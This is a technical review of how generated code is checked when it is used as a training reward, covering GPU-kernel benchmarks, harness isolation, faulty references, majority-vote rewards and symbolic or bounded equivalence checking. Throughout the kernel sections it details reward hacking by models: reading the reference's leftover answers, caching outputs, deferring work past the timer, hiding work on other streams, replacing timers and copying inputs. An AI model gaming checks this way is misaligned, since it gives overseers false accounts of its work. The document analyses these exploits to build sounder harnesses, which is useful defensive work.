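Sakana AI's robust-kbench also lowered earlier estimates of speedup. According to the AI company Turing, the measured speedup fell from 3.13x to 1.49x when contaminated tasks were removed. About three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared, although the remaining tasks may also have offered less room for improvement. According to *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026), robust-kbench also documented kernels that pass visible tests and fail hidden ones.

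### When the harness gives away the answer

Better inputs can expose a kernel that relies on positive numbers. They can't expose one that gets the right answer from somewhere else. Baronio and colleagues found that KernelBench's harness allowed this by accident:

1. The harness runs the PyTorch reference, which writes the right answer to GPU memory.
2. PyTorch releases that memory for reuse but does not erase it.
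3. The candidate kernel requests memory for its own output and receives the same block.
4. The kernel computes only part of the output and leaves the rest of the block as it was.
5. The harness compares the block with the right answer and finds that they match.

This exploit works for any input, because the reference supplies a new answer each time. In principle, a kernel that computes nothing could pass. The reward formula assumes that a program's output depends only on the program and its input. A harness has to enforce that by *isolation*, which means keeping the candidate away from the reference's answers, its own earlier outputs, the clock and the code that compares results. If isolation fails, the failure rate can be zero for every input generator.

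Baronio and colleagues fixed this fault by running the candidate before the reference. They also saw simpler exploits, mostly in early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model. Some programs copied the PyTorch reference, and others fell back on it when their own kernel failed. These programs return the right answer, so comparing outputs cannot reject them, but rewarding them does not teach the model to write kernels. The researchers gave zero reward to any program containing certain PyTorch calls or error-handling keywords. They also switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which gains less from exploits because it can solve more tasks without them.

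In *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the harness tested each kernel on 1,000 random inputs because the researchers considered the five used in earlier work too few. By the rule of three, a clean run of 1,000 rules out failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Training nevertheless produced several kinds of exploit:

- **Cached results.** Some programs saved an output together with the memory address of its input. When a new input arrived at the same address, they returned the old output. This usually gave a wrong answer, but in a few tasks the old and new answers were close enough to pass.
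- **Deferred computation.** Some programs returned an object that only looked like a result. The calculation ran when the harness compared the outputs, after the clock had stopped.
- **Uncounted work.** A GPU can run several queues of work, called *streams*, at the same time, and the harness timed only the main one. Of 250 generated programs, 82 moved work to other streams, which produced a false overall speedup of 18 times.
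- **Smaller problems.** Some programs reduced settings such as the number of examples to process, so there was less to compute.

A program that defers computation or does work the timer doesn't count can still produce the right output for every input. Only the measured time is wrong, so more test inputs would not expose the exploit. Some caching can be caught by using inputs with more varied answers, which would expose a reused one. But this would not catch a program that saves its output during the correctness check and replays it while the harness times the same input, because that output is correct.

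Such exploits also appear without further training on the benchmark. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), automatic checks rejected 589 submissions from an AI agent, or 14.5% of the total. The most common exploit, in 259 submissions, was to compute at lower precision than the task required and convert the result back, which kept the output within the allowed error. Another 134 replaced the timing functions, 100 hid work on other streams and 67 reused cached outputs. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) identifies six types of exploit in a training run. In several of them, PyTorch does the computation and the custom kernel only copies the result or never runs.

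### Changing the inputs

Hidden distributions work best when the model can't predict them. The four versions in KernelBench-Verified are fixed, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate them. Training makes this more likely, because the model can learn from the reward which shortcuts still pass. A harness could randomize the scale, sign and spread of the input values for each task and training step, as long as the inputs remain valid.

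Zhang and colleagues still found faults when they had two models inspect the 453 kernels that passed all four versions and were faster than PyTorch. Six kernels were flagged by both models, and the researchers judged four of these to be exploits and two to be legitimate. One of the four replaced a calculation of a vector's length with a constant that is right unless part of the vector is zero, which never happened in the tests. Eight other kernels, each flagged by only one model, were incorrect simplifications whose outputs happened to fall within the tolerance, according to the researchers. Therefore, more than four wrong kernels probably survived.

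One of the four exploits, however, looks correct. The task is to compute the running product of the numbers in each row. Once the product reaches zero, the kernel stops multiplying and fills the rest of the row with zeros, which is correct as long as the remaining numbers are finite. But with values between 0 and 1, the product becomes so small that it rounds to zero after about 150 of the 32,768 numbers, so the kernel skips nearly all the work. Its reported 4.3-times speedup would probably disappear on numbers close to 1. Test inputs therefore need to be realistic for measuring speed as well as correctness, but KernelBench-Verified still measures speed only on the original distribution.

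In all four cases, the new kernels no longer contained the exploits when the prompt left out the input code and included only the program and a general description of its inputs. But someone had to write those descriptions by hand, and during training a model could still learn about the inputs from its rewards.

A tighter tolerance would catch some of these programs but would also reject some correct ones. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. They attribute the drop mainly to valid kernels that add numbers in a different order.

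Varying the input's shape is more controversial. Zhu and colleagues recommend it, and it would catch kernels that read beyond their data. Zhang and colleagues object that good kernels are often written for one shape. In one task, GPT-5.5 hardcoded a loop over 64 channels, which let the compiler remove the loop and keep all intermediate values in the chip's fastest memory. The kernel was 2.2 times faster than PyTorch, though it would give wrong answers with 128 channels, which the task never uses.

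Each position makes sense for different tasks. Testing other shapes causes false fails when the shape is a precondition, while testing only one causes false passes when the kernel has to work in a general library. The prompt should therefore state which shapes the kernel must support, and the harness should test only those. *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, tests kernels across varied shapes, number formats and settings, with 20 public and 80 hidden cases for each operation.

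### Isolating the program

Fixing the harness requires a separate measure for each thing the candidate could read or change:

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the output memory before each run | Passing off leftover data as a new result | Reading an answer stored elsewhere in memory |
| Run the candidate before the reference | Reading the reference's answer to the current input | Reusing the candidate's own earlier outputs |
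| Run the candidate and reference in separate processes | Changing the reference or reading its memory | Interfering with a clock inside the candidate's process |
| Wait for all streams before stopping the clock | Hiding work on another stream | Streams that the harness fails to detect |
| Require an ordinary tensor with allocated memory | Returning an object that computes the result later | Calling PyTorch instead of a custom kernel |

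Zhu and colleagues note that KernelBench already evaluated each kernel in its own process, but it ran the reference first in that same process, so the separation did not protect the answer. Gao and colleagues start a new process for each operation and also forbid caching, deferred computation and tampering with the clock. They still restrict kernels that use several streams, because their software cannot always detect every stream, and they have people review precompiled code.

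Comparing a kernel's runtime with the hardware's physical limit can reveal some exploits without identifying how they work. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* estimates the shortest time in which the hardware could do a task and treats anything faster as an error. For the ReLU task, the chip has to read about 6.4 gigabytes and write the same amount. The NVIDIA H200 that Zhang and colleagues used can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so a kernel that does the full task needs at least 2.7 milliseconds. A speedup of 374 times would be possible only if PyTorch took about a second. However, this check misses a kernel that skips half the work but still takes longer than the minimum, and it flags mathematically correct shortcuts on tasks whose output is constant.

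Li and colleagues added a model that inspects the code whenever the reward jumps, using a growing database of known exploits. An exploit with a modest speedup might not trigger an inspection. The researchers also limited normalized rewards to between −1.5 and 1.5, which would cut the +3.87 in the earlier example to +1.5. This limit slows the spread of an exploit, but the exploit still earns a reward. The researchers could block some exploits only after learning about them. For example, their own checks missed the deferred computation, which GitHub users discovered.

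*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) avoids much of the problem by testing kernels inside the software that would use them. It measures how quickly a complete language model responds and whether its answers remain accurate. Postponing work doesn't make a kernel score as faster on this test, because the user still has to wait for the result. But running a complete model takes far longer than testing one kernel, so this approach seems better suited to auditing a sample of highly rewarded kernels than to scoring every rollout.

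## What if the reference is wrong, ambiguous or missing?

Isolation stops a program from tampering with the comparison, but the comparison can still mislead. A harness that compares outputs treats every disagreement as an error in the generated program, but the reference may have the bug, or the task may allow both outputs. Many tasks have no reference, and some training methods then rely on agreement among programs the model generates.

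### Bugs in the reference

Suppose the reference for a leap-year task is the function that ignores the century rule:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

A leap-year reference that counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year is wrong for years such as 1900. A correct program disagrees with this reference on 0.75% of random years, so a test with 20 random years rejects the correct program about 14% of the time, and a test with 200 rejects it about 78% of the time. A program with the same bug as the reference always passes. More thorough testing therefore makes a wrong reference more harmful.

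Liu and colleagues found this problem even in widely used benchmarks, as did Holloway and colleagues. The usual remedy is to run a second, independently written program and discard the inputs on which the two disagree. This misses any error that both programs share. It also removes the inputs that matter most. For example, if the two programs disagree on century years and those years are discarded, a program that ignores the century rule passes every test. Repairing the reference is better if someone can work out which program is right.

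### Disagreements between correct programs

Some tasks have several valid answers. *LLM-Based Test Generation* gives the example of sorting objects with equal keys:

```python
people = [("Ana", 30), ("Ben", 25), ("Cy", 30)]
sorted(people, key=lambda p: p[1])   # Ben, Ana, Cy
```

Python's sort keeps people of the same age in their original order. If the task only asks for ascending ages, Ben, Cy, Ana is also correct, but a direct comparison rejects it. The solution is a *checker*, a program that reads the input and the output and checks whether the output is valid. A checker is a set of properties, so it can have the same gaps. If the task did require ties to keep their order, a checker that ignored ties would accept programs that reorder them.

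In other cases the task doesn't say what should happen:

```python
def average(xs):
    return sum(xs) / len(xs) if xs else 0
```

If the prompt only asks for the average of a list, a program may either return 0 or raise an error for an empty list. The harness can narrow the input domain to non-empty lists, but then a program that loops forever on an empty list also passes. If users are likely to pass empty lists, it is better to state the required behaviour in the prompt.

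*Undefined behaviour* goes further, because the programming language itself places no requirement on what the program does. In C, examples include reading past the end of an array and overflowing a signed integer:

```c
int wraps(int x) { return x + 1 < x; }
```

If `x` is the largest possible integer, the addition may wrap around to the smallest one, and the function returns 1. But a C compiler may also assume that signed overflow never happens, treat `x + 1 < x` as always false, and make the function return 0. The same reference can therefore give different answers with different compilers or settings, so a translation has no right answer to match for this input. In Rust, by default, the same addition stops the program in a debug build and wraps around in a release build.

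The remedy for undefined behaviour in the reference is to compile the reference with a sanitizer and discard the inputs it flags. The translation can then do anything on those inputs, including crash. Sanitizers also miss some kinds of undefined behaviour, so a few meaningless comparisons may remain.

Finally, a correct program may not even agree with itself:

```python
def unique(words):
    return list(set(words))
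```

Python can print a set of words in a different order each time it starts. Sorting the reference's output and the generated code's output before comparing them solves this. This is an example of *normalization*, which converts outputs to a standard form. But sorting would accept every wrong order in a task where order matters, such as ranking search results. Tolerances similarly allow for rounding differences, but they also accept small errors.

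Randomness is harder to handle. Fixing the random seed makes each program repeatable, but two correct programs that use the random numbers differently will still produce different outputs. For a function that shuffles a list, the harness can check that the output keeps every element, but a function that returns its input unchanged would pass. Catching subtler faults requires statistical tests. A common mistake is to swap each element with the one at a random position anywhere in the list. With three elements, this gives each of the six possible orders a probability of 4/27 or 5/27 instead of 1/6. Detecting the difference reliably takes more than a thousand runs.

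### How often a difference is an error

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured what disagreements mean in real software. They used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from Python projects, which developers had screened for quality. Three AI tools had produced 877 patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Wang and colleagues built a system called PatchDiff to compare each patch with the developers' own fix:

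1. PatchDiff traces the developers' tests to find functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code.
2. For each of up to ten such functions, GPT-4o mini reads both patches and writes tests that should pass with one and fail with the other.
3. If the tests don't separate the patches and some fail with both, the model gets up to two chances to repair them so that they pass with the developers' fix.
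4. PatchDiff runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test only if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference in 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Running all of the projects' existing tests would have missed 215 of these. Targeting tests at the difference between two patches seems to matter a lot. On a subset of 133 patches, PatchDiff found differences in 56, while two general-purpose test generators found none, partly because they often failed to produce any tests.

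Wang and colleagues then reviewed 77 of the 260 patches by hand:

| Verdict | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 | The algebra library SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when evaluation was off. The patch skipped the check, so points that did have imaginary coordinates were also accepted. |
| Correct | 4 | In two cases, the developers' fix included changes unrelated to the issue. In the other two, the test used invalid inputs. |
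| Uncertain | 51 | The plotting library matplotlib could not save a figure because of its canvas. The patch left the canvas empty after loading, while the developers' fix kept it available. The issue did not specify either. |

Based on the sample, an estimated 11% of the patches that passed the benchmark were wrong, which inflated the tools' success rates by about six percentage points. The tools are now old, so the exact rate matters less than the large number of uncertain cases.

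A reward has to assign those cases a score. If it rejects every patch that differs from the developers' fix, between 4 and 55 of the 77 rejections (5% to 71%) are false fails. If it accepts them all, between 22 and 73 are false passes. A better harness could not narrow these ranges much, because the reviewers could not tell what the correct behaviour was even with the issue, the code, the tests and the developers' fix.

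Following the reference anyway would train the model to guess what the developers happened to choose, as with the pandas warning whose exact wording the hidden test required. It is probably more useful to settle such differences before training, for example by having a person add the missing requirement to the prompt or remove the test that depends on it. For evaluation, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, similarly consider a difference strong evidence of an error when the input is valid and the requirement determines the answer. Otherwise, they consider it a reason to look more closely.

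Several correct solutions to the same task can also reveal tests tied to one implementation. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) judges test suites by whether they accept several correct patches for an issue and reject several incorrect ones. It started with 1,144 tasks, and a model audited their official tests for weak assertions and for assertions that depend on one implementation. The audit and a difficulty filter left 619 tasks.

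### Training on unchecked references

The most direct evidence on how wrong references affect training comes from Zhu and colleagues' work on CodeV-R1. They normally kept a task only if DeepSeek-R1 had reproduced the original circuit from its description. In one task of the kind this check removes, the original code was an empty module, but DeepSeek-V3 had described it as a 32-bit divider, so no working divider could have matched the reference.

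For comparison, they built a set of about 14,000 tasks without this check, using DeepSeek-R1's circuit as the reference for each. To keep the difficulty similar, they chose tasks on which two smaller models had failed to match that circuit in five attempts. They then trained the same starting model with the same settings on this set and on the 3,100 checked tasks. The reward on the unchecked set was notably lower throughout training.

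Zhu and colleagues present this result only as a curve. They don't give benchmark scores for the model trained on unchecked references or say how many of the references were wrong. The lower reward is also hard to interpret, because each run was scored against its own references. If 30% of the references were wrong and no rollout matched them, a model that solved 60% of the tasks would have an average reward of 0.42. The unchecked tasks may also have been harder, since they included those that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. The experiment shows that unchecked references are associated with lower rewards, but not how much they harm the model.

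The harm from a wrong reference probably depends on whether the model makes the same mistakes. If no rollout matches the reference, it only wastes compute, but if some do, the update reinforces the mistake. This was a risk here because the starting model had learned from DeepSeek-R1's own answers and could easily have picked up its errors.

The equivalence check has a similar weakness. Zhu and colleagues prove that a successful round trip from code to description and back implies a correct description, but only by assuming that the two models don't make matching errors. In their example of such errors, one model describes an adder as a multiplier, and the other, asked for a multiplier, writes an adder. The circuits match, so the task passes the check with a wrong description.

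### Agreement in place of a reference

When there is no reference, a harness can run several of the model's programs on the same inputs and treat the most common output as correct. Mughal and Bilal consider this the least independent kind of reference, after a separately developed program, which is the most independent, and a comparison among existing programs.

*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* describes one such method, ERPO. It uses *test-time reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on the problems it has to solve, without their answers. For each problem, the model writes ten inputs from the problem statement and then 16 programs. A program's score is the share of inputs on which it gives the most common output.

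Suppose we score five leap-year programs on four inputs. Programs A, B and C check only whether the year is divisible by 4. D rejects all century years, and E is correct.

| Program | 1900 | 2000 | 2023 | 2024 | Score | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | true | true | false | true | 1.00 | +0.75 |
| D | false | false | false | true | 0.50 | −1.75 |
| E (correct) | false | true | false | true | 0.75 | −0.50 |
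| Most common output | true | true | false | true | | |

The vote is wrong for 1900, so the three programs with the shared mistake get the highest score. The update makes them more likely and the correct program less likely.

Drawing more samples does not fix this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses votes between two possible answers. If each sample is right with probability at most $\tfrac12 - \gamma$, the majority of $m$ samples is wrong with probability at least

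$$1 - e^{-2m\gamma^2}.$$

This approaches 1 as $m$ grows. For example, if 40% of a model's programs handle 1900 correctly, the wrong answer wins the majority vote about 68% of the time with five programs and about 98% of the time with 101.

Wrong programs often get a perfect score. Among the programs with full agreement on LiveCodeBench, 44.2% of those from Qwen3-4B and 51.9% of those from Qwen3-8B failed the hidden tests. Not all of these are shared mistakes, because the generated inputs can also miss a bug. One problem asked for the sum $1 + N + N^2 + \dots + N^M$, or "inf" if the sum exceeded a billion. All 16 programs agreed on all ten generated inputs, but for $N = 2$ and $M = 29$, two of them printed the sum, 1,073,741,823, instead of "inf".

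Low agreement is a more reliable sign that a program is wrong than high agreement is that it is correct. Of the programs that matched the most common output on at most half of the inputs, 92.0% from the smaller model and 91.3% from the larger one were wrong. Part of this difference arises because about 74% of all the models' programs were wrong. Given that failure rate, high agreement is also informative, but it is not enough to certify a program.

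*Majority Voting for Code Generation* (Launer, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) tested the vote both for selecting programs and for training. The researchers ran 64 programs per problem on LiveCodeBench's own test inputs, without the expected outputs, and selected the program whose outputs agreed most with those of the others. This raised the accuracy of another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 30.8% to 41.2%. Training the model to match the vote raised its average accuracy to 36.9%, but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 48.9% to 45.0%. Voting after training reached 40.5%, slightly below the 41.2% from voting before training.

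The uncertainty in these figures is large, but the share solved in 64 attempts fell in all four training setups. The model seems mainly to have learned to give the answer that a vote would already have picked. Launer and colleagues attribute this limit to programs that agree on wrong solutions, since programs that share a mistake are all rewarded together. In mathematics, wrong answers often differ, so most of them get no reward even when the vote picks a wrong one.

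ERPO tries to avoid this by using agreement only to discourage programs. It calculates the usual GRPO advantages and then sets those of the top-scoring half to zero. In the leap-year example, the update would no longer reinforce A, B and C, but it would still discourage the correct program because D and E would keep their negative advantages. The method relies on most low-scoring programs being wrong. It also penalizes the model when its outputs become too random, because a simpler method that only discouraged low-scoring programs eventually collapsed in this way.

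Training Qwen3-4B directly on agreement raised its first-attempt accuracy on LiveCodeBench only from 26.0% to 27.8%, and lowered the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 34.4% to 30.9%. ERPO raised the two figures to 36.7% and 46.3%. It also raised average first-attempt accuracy from 13.8% to 25.4% on three other benchmarks that were not used in training. Even training on the correct answers to each problem's public tests did less well than ERPO, reaching 33.8% first-attempt accuracy on LiveCodeBench and 14.3% on the others. But none of the experiments replaced the agreement scores with random ones, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from agreement and how much from the way ERPO updates the model.

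In *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes both programs and tests, including the expected outputs. The system runs every program on every test and uses a fixed rule to choose a group of programs that probably work, such as those that pass the most tests. Programs in the group earn a reward of 1. A test earns 1 if a program chosen from the group passes it, plus a bonus for catching mutants of that program. Without the bonus, a test such as `assert True` would earn full reward. If the chosen program is wrong, though, the first part of the reward favours tests that expect its wrong outputs.

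Fan and colleagues also found that the rewards became less accurate during training, a problem they call *selector drift*. A rule that suits the original model's programs and tests may not suit the ones it writes later in training. They adjusted the rule during training, using as few as ten problems with known answers. Without any known answers, their best rule improved a 7-billion-parameter model's code generation by 14.5% relative to its starting score. With the adjustment, the gain was 21.6%, close to the gain from training with correct answers for every problem.

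## What do symbolic execution and bounded equivalence checking add?

Checking generated code against a vote or a reference program tests it only on the inputs that the harness runs, and a rare fault may take thousands of random inputs to appear. *Symbolic execution* derives inputs from the code itself. It runs the program on symbols instead of concrete values, records the conditions for following each path through the code, and uses a solver to find an input that meets each path's conditions.

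### One function, then two

This function returns the number of days in February:

```python
def february(year):
    if year % 400 == 0: return 29
    if year % 100 == 0: return 28
    if year % 4 == 0: return 29
    return 28
```

The tool starts with an unknown year. At each `if` it follows both branches and notes the condition for each one. This gives four paths, and the solver finds a year for every one of them:

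| Condition on the year | Result | Year from the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Divisible by 400 | 29 | 2000 |
| Divisible by 100 but not by 400 | 28 | 1900 |
| Divisible by 4 but not by 100 | 29 | 2024 |
| Not divisible by 4 | 28 | 2023 |

The solver can also prove that no input follows a particular path. Suppose a model swapped the first two tests. A year would then have to be divisible by 400 but not by 100 to reach the line for years divisible by 400 and return 29 there. No such year exists, so that line never takes effect and the function returns the wrong answer for 2000.

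These inputs still need an oracle. If there is a reference program, the tool can run it and the generated program on the same unknown input and ask the solver for a value on which they differ. Suppose the function above is the reference, and the generated program returns 29 whenever the year is divisible by 4. The tool pairs each path of one program with each path of the other. For every pair with different results, it asks the solver for a year that satisfies the conditions of both paths. One pair requires a year divisible by 4 and by 100 but not by 400, and the solver returns 1900.

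Now consider a correct program that looks quite different:

```python
def february(year):
    return 29 if year % (16 if year % 25 == 0 else 4) == 0 else 28
```

Here the solver proves that no such year exists for any conflicting pair. Testing random years without finding one would not prove this.

### The bound and the three outcomes

Loops make this much harder. If a loop contains an `if`, each pass can double the number of paths, so 20 passes can produce over a million. *Bounded equivalence checking* therefore proves agreement only up to a limit, usually on one or more of the following:

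- **Loop iterations.** The tool copies out the loop body a fixed number of times and ignores later passes. A counter that goes wrong on its 1,000th tick would pass a check of 100 ticks.
- **Input size.** The faulty quicksort agrees with a correct sort on every list of up to one element. With a limit of two, the solver finds `[0, 0]`.
- **Word width.** A check on 8-bit integers cannot find a fault that appears only at 1,000, because an 8-bit integer has only 256 possible values.

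The check then ends in one of three ways. It can return a counterexample, which the harness can confirm by running both programs. It can prove that the programs agree within the bound, although this means little if the analysis never reached the comparison. Or it can give no answer, because the solver ran out of time or the code used something the tool cannot model.

### LLM-VeriOpt: a solver inside the reward

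The compiler framework LLVM translates a program into intermediate code and improves it in many steps before producing machine code. Alive2 is a bounded checker for that intermediate code. It tests for *refinement* rather than strict equality. The new program may do anything where the original has undefined behaviour, but must give the same result everywhere else. This avoids having to find and discard the inputs that cause undefined behaviour first.

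Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-VeriOpt*, put Alive2 into a training reward. Their 3-billion-parameter Qwen model receives one function in unoptimized LLVM code and has to write a faster equivalent. The examples come from *instcombine*, a handwritten LLVM step that simplifies short sequences of instructions. The reward is

$$r = t\,\bigl(1 + a(1 + m)\bigr) + b.$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the answer has the required format, $a$ is 1 if Alive2 proves the new code correct, and $m$ is 1 if it matches instcombine's output exactly. The last term, $b$, is a score between 0 and 1 for textual similarity to that output. With some made-up values for $b$, the rewards are:

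| Answer | $t$ | $a$ | $m$ | $b$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wrong program, nearly identical to instcombine's output | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.95 |
| Correct program, written differently | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 2.40 |
| Exact match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

A verified program earns at least 2, whatever its similarity score $b$. A wrong program in the right format earns $1 + b$, which is always less than 2 because only an exact match with instcombine's output has $b = 1$, and Alive2 has already verified that output for every training example. Similarity therefore helps to rank the wrong programs, which gives the model something to learn from early on, but it never places one of them above a correct program.

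The formula also rewards a model for returning its input unchanged, because the copy passes the check. A copy with a similarity of 0.5 earns 2.5. If a real attempt earns 4 when it succeeds and 1.9 when it fails, it must succeed more than about 29% of the time to beat copying on average. Alive2 verified 73.2% of the untrained model's outputs, but 56.8% of all outputs were copies and only 16.4% were new and correct.

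Reinforcement learning on this reward alone brought the verified share to just 50.1%, although the model now made real changes and its code was faster. Fang and colleagues used the failures from that run as training material:

1. They collected the failed programs together with Alive2's error messages.
2. They trained a fresh copy of the model on examples that contain a wrong program, the error message and the corrected program, along with examples that are right the first time.
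3. They resumed reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for predicting Alive2's verdict. Agreeing that a program is correct earns 1. Agreeing that it is wrong earns between 0.5 and 1, depending on how closely the model's explanation resembles Alive2's message.
4. In the last stage, they stopped comparing the code with instcombine's output. A program now earned nothing unless Alive2 verified it and its estimated running time was shorter than the input's, so copying no longer paid.

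On 4,386 held-out functions, Alive2 verified 89.9% of the final model's outputs, and only 1.5% were copies. The share of outputs that were both new and correct rose from 16.4% to about 88%. With the original code kept wherever verification failed, the model's average speedup over unoptimized code was 2.30 times, compared with 2.39 times for instcombine. The model's code was faster than instcombine's for 20.1% of the functions and slower for 22.6%. Choosing the faster version of each function gave a 17% gain over instcombine alone. For example, one function stored two zeros in memory and read them back. Instcombine kept these steps, while the model reduced the function to returning zero.

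Fang and colleagues calculated the 2.3-fold figure by adding up LLVM's estimated delay for each instruction, without timing the programs. They consider this method adequate for small local changes but not for larger ones such as loop unrolling. An existing compiler step already achieves slightly more than 2.3-fold by the same measure.

The functions are also short. Fang and colleagues removed everything over 2,048 tokens because language models handle long inputs less well, and chose instcombine partly because its changes are local. They also removed training pairs on which Alive2 timed out, and built the held-out set in the same way. Alive2 failed to reach a verdict on only 1.5% of the final outputs, but given that selection, the figure is weak evidence about longer code. Even on these short functions, they found a couple of cases in which Alive2's verdict was wrong, probably because of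 loops.

### Comparing C with Rust

In translation, the two programs are in different languages, so comparing them directly requires a common form. *RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) compiles each C function and its Rust translation to LLVM's intermediate code, then runs both on unknown arguments with KLEE, a symbolic execution engine. Each return value becomes an expression, such as "the argument plus 40".

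RustAssure compares the expressions as graphs instead of using a solver to check whether they are equal. It removes steps that only the Rust compiler adds, then counts the edits needed to turn one graph into the other. If no edits are needed, it treats the expressions as equivalent. Bai and Palit chose this method because it was simpler to build, but equal expressions with different shapes, such as $x(y+1)$ and $xy+x$, may be mistaken for errors.

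RustAssure treats the result of each call to another function as a new symbolic value. It can therefore check a function even when the functions it calls don't compile, but it could miss a mistake in the arguments passed to them.

One bug it found was in a function that decodes text. Given the invalid byte pair C2 41, the C version reported an error and stored the first byte, C2, in an output argument. The Rust version reported the same error but stored 02. The library's own tests missed this because they checked only the error code.

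Across five C libraries, GPT-4o translated 158 of 176 functions into Rust that compiled, and 72% of the output values had matching expressions. Bai and Palit checked two of the libraries by hand. About 86% and 88% of the functions that RustAssure flagged there were wrong, and they found no bug that it had missed. As a reward, RustAssure would therefore give few false passes on such code and a moderate number of false fails. But the symbolic runs for GPT-4o's translations took 5 to 15 hours per library on eight processor cores. They were also not exhaustive, because they treated Rust strings and array slices as 100 elements long and left 9% to 27% of the Rust instructions unexecuted.

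Bai and Palit also compared RustAssure with FLUORINE, a translator that tests its output by fuzzing the C and Rust versions together. Of 31 functions that FLUORINE had translated, 10 passed its own fuzzing, while the symbolic comparison found 25 equivalent. Of 20 faulty functions that RustAssure had caught, FLUORINE detected one. However, most of FLUORINE's failures were crashes, and 14 of the 20 faulty functions had argument types that its fuzzer could not handle. The comparison mainly shows that a harness is easier to apply to the intermediate code, which has few types. It doesn't show how many of these bugs a working fuzzer would have found.

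### Estimating correctness without a reference

The same comparison can group a model's own samples. Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, had a model write five programs per problem and put two programs in the same cluster if symbolic execution found no input that separated them. They then computed an uncertainty score,

$$H = -\sum_{c} \log p(c),$$

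where $p(c)$ is the share of programs in cluster $c$. If all five programs behave alike, the score is 0. If they split four to one, it is about 1.8, and if all five differ, it is about 8.

With GPT-3.5 on easy LiveCodeBench problems, this score had a correlation of −0.51 with the share of tests passed, so code with more disagreement tended to be less correct. The probability that the model assigned to its answer had a correlation of only 0.17. A cutoff on a version of the score that weighted programs by the model's probabilities classified 81.2% of answers correctly and wrongly rejected 17.5%, where a correct answer was one that passed at least 90% of the tests. This leaves about 1.3% wrongly accepted, although the paper reports 0.01%. These results come from old models.

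Clustering removes the dependence on which test inputs the model happens to write. It still has the weakness of voting, since programs with the same mistake form one cluster.

Symbolic execution can also be used before training rather than during it. *Integrating Symbolic Execution into the Fine-Tuning of Code-Generating LLMs* (Sakharova, Anand and Mezini, 2025), a student workshop paper, used it to build data for a reward model, a network that predicts how good a program is. This reward model predicted program quality considerably better than the one in CodeRL, an earlier system, but the code-writing models trained with it performed about the same as CodeRL's.

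### Where solvers give up

Short code can also cause timeouts. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of replacing the comparison $\lfloor x/y \rfloor \cdot y \le x$ with "true". For positive integers, a person can see at once that this is correct, but Alive2 had not produced a result for 32-bit integers after two hours. Its solver rewrites multiplication and division as circuits on individual bits, which hides the algebra that makes the problem easy.

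Floating-point numbers are difficult because the solver has to model the rounding in every operation. A check for exact equality would also report harmless rounding differences, so it needs a tolerance, as testing does.

To analyse a library call, a tool needs either the library's code or a model of what it does. KLEE does not support Rust's standard library, so Bai and Palit had to compile it and link it to every function. There is no code to analyse for what a file or server returns, so someone has to specify the possible results.

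### What should "no answer" earn?

The simplest choice is to treat "no answer" as a failure, as LLM-VeriOpt's reward does by setting $a$ to 0. Only proved programs can then get the full reward, so correct programs that are hard to verify may not get it. Suppose a model can write either a fast program or a simple one. The fast program is correct 90% of the time, but the solver can settle only half of cases. The simple program is correct 80% of the time, and the solver can always settle it. If verified programs get 1 and all others get 0, the fast program gets 0.45 on average and the simple one 0.80. Training therefore favours the simple program, although it is wrong twice as often.

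Trained models show signs of this caution. *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026), which also checks a model's output with Alive2, reports that verification encourages conservative changes, and its model did not outperform the conventional optimizer it learned from. In one of LLM-VeriOpt's examples, instcombine computed the constant −159 in advance, while the model left seven arithmetic instructions in place. Fang and colleagues think training discouraged the model from doing arithmetic it often gets wrong. In a compiler this caution is tolerable because the original code is always available and only speed is lost, but it is more serious when the task needs a complicated program.

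Treating "no answer" as a pass is much worse, because any program that stalls the solver would earn the full reward, even if it is wrong. A model could learn to stall the solver by adding a few multiplications. When Sharma and David cluster programs, they count two as equivalent if ten seconds pass without a counterexample. That may do little harm in a one-off estimate, but in training it would reward code that is hard to analyse.

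An intermediate reward for timeouts has a similar problem on hard tasks. *From Reasoning to Code* (2025) trains a model to write programs in the logic language Prolog. A right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer −1, a program that doesn't run −0.5, and a program that produces nothing within five seconds −0.1. The time limit applies to the program rather than to a solver, but the incentive is the same. A model with probability $p$ of being right gets an average reward of $2p - 1$ by answering, so when $p$ is below 0.45, it gets a higher reward by writing an endless loop.

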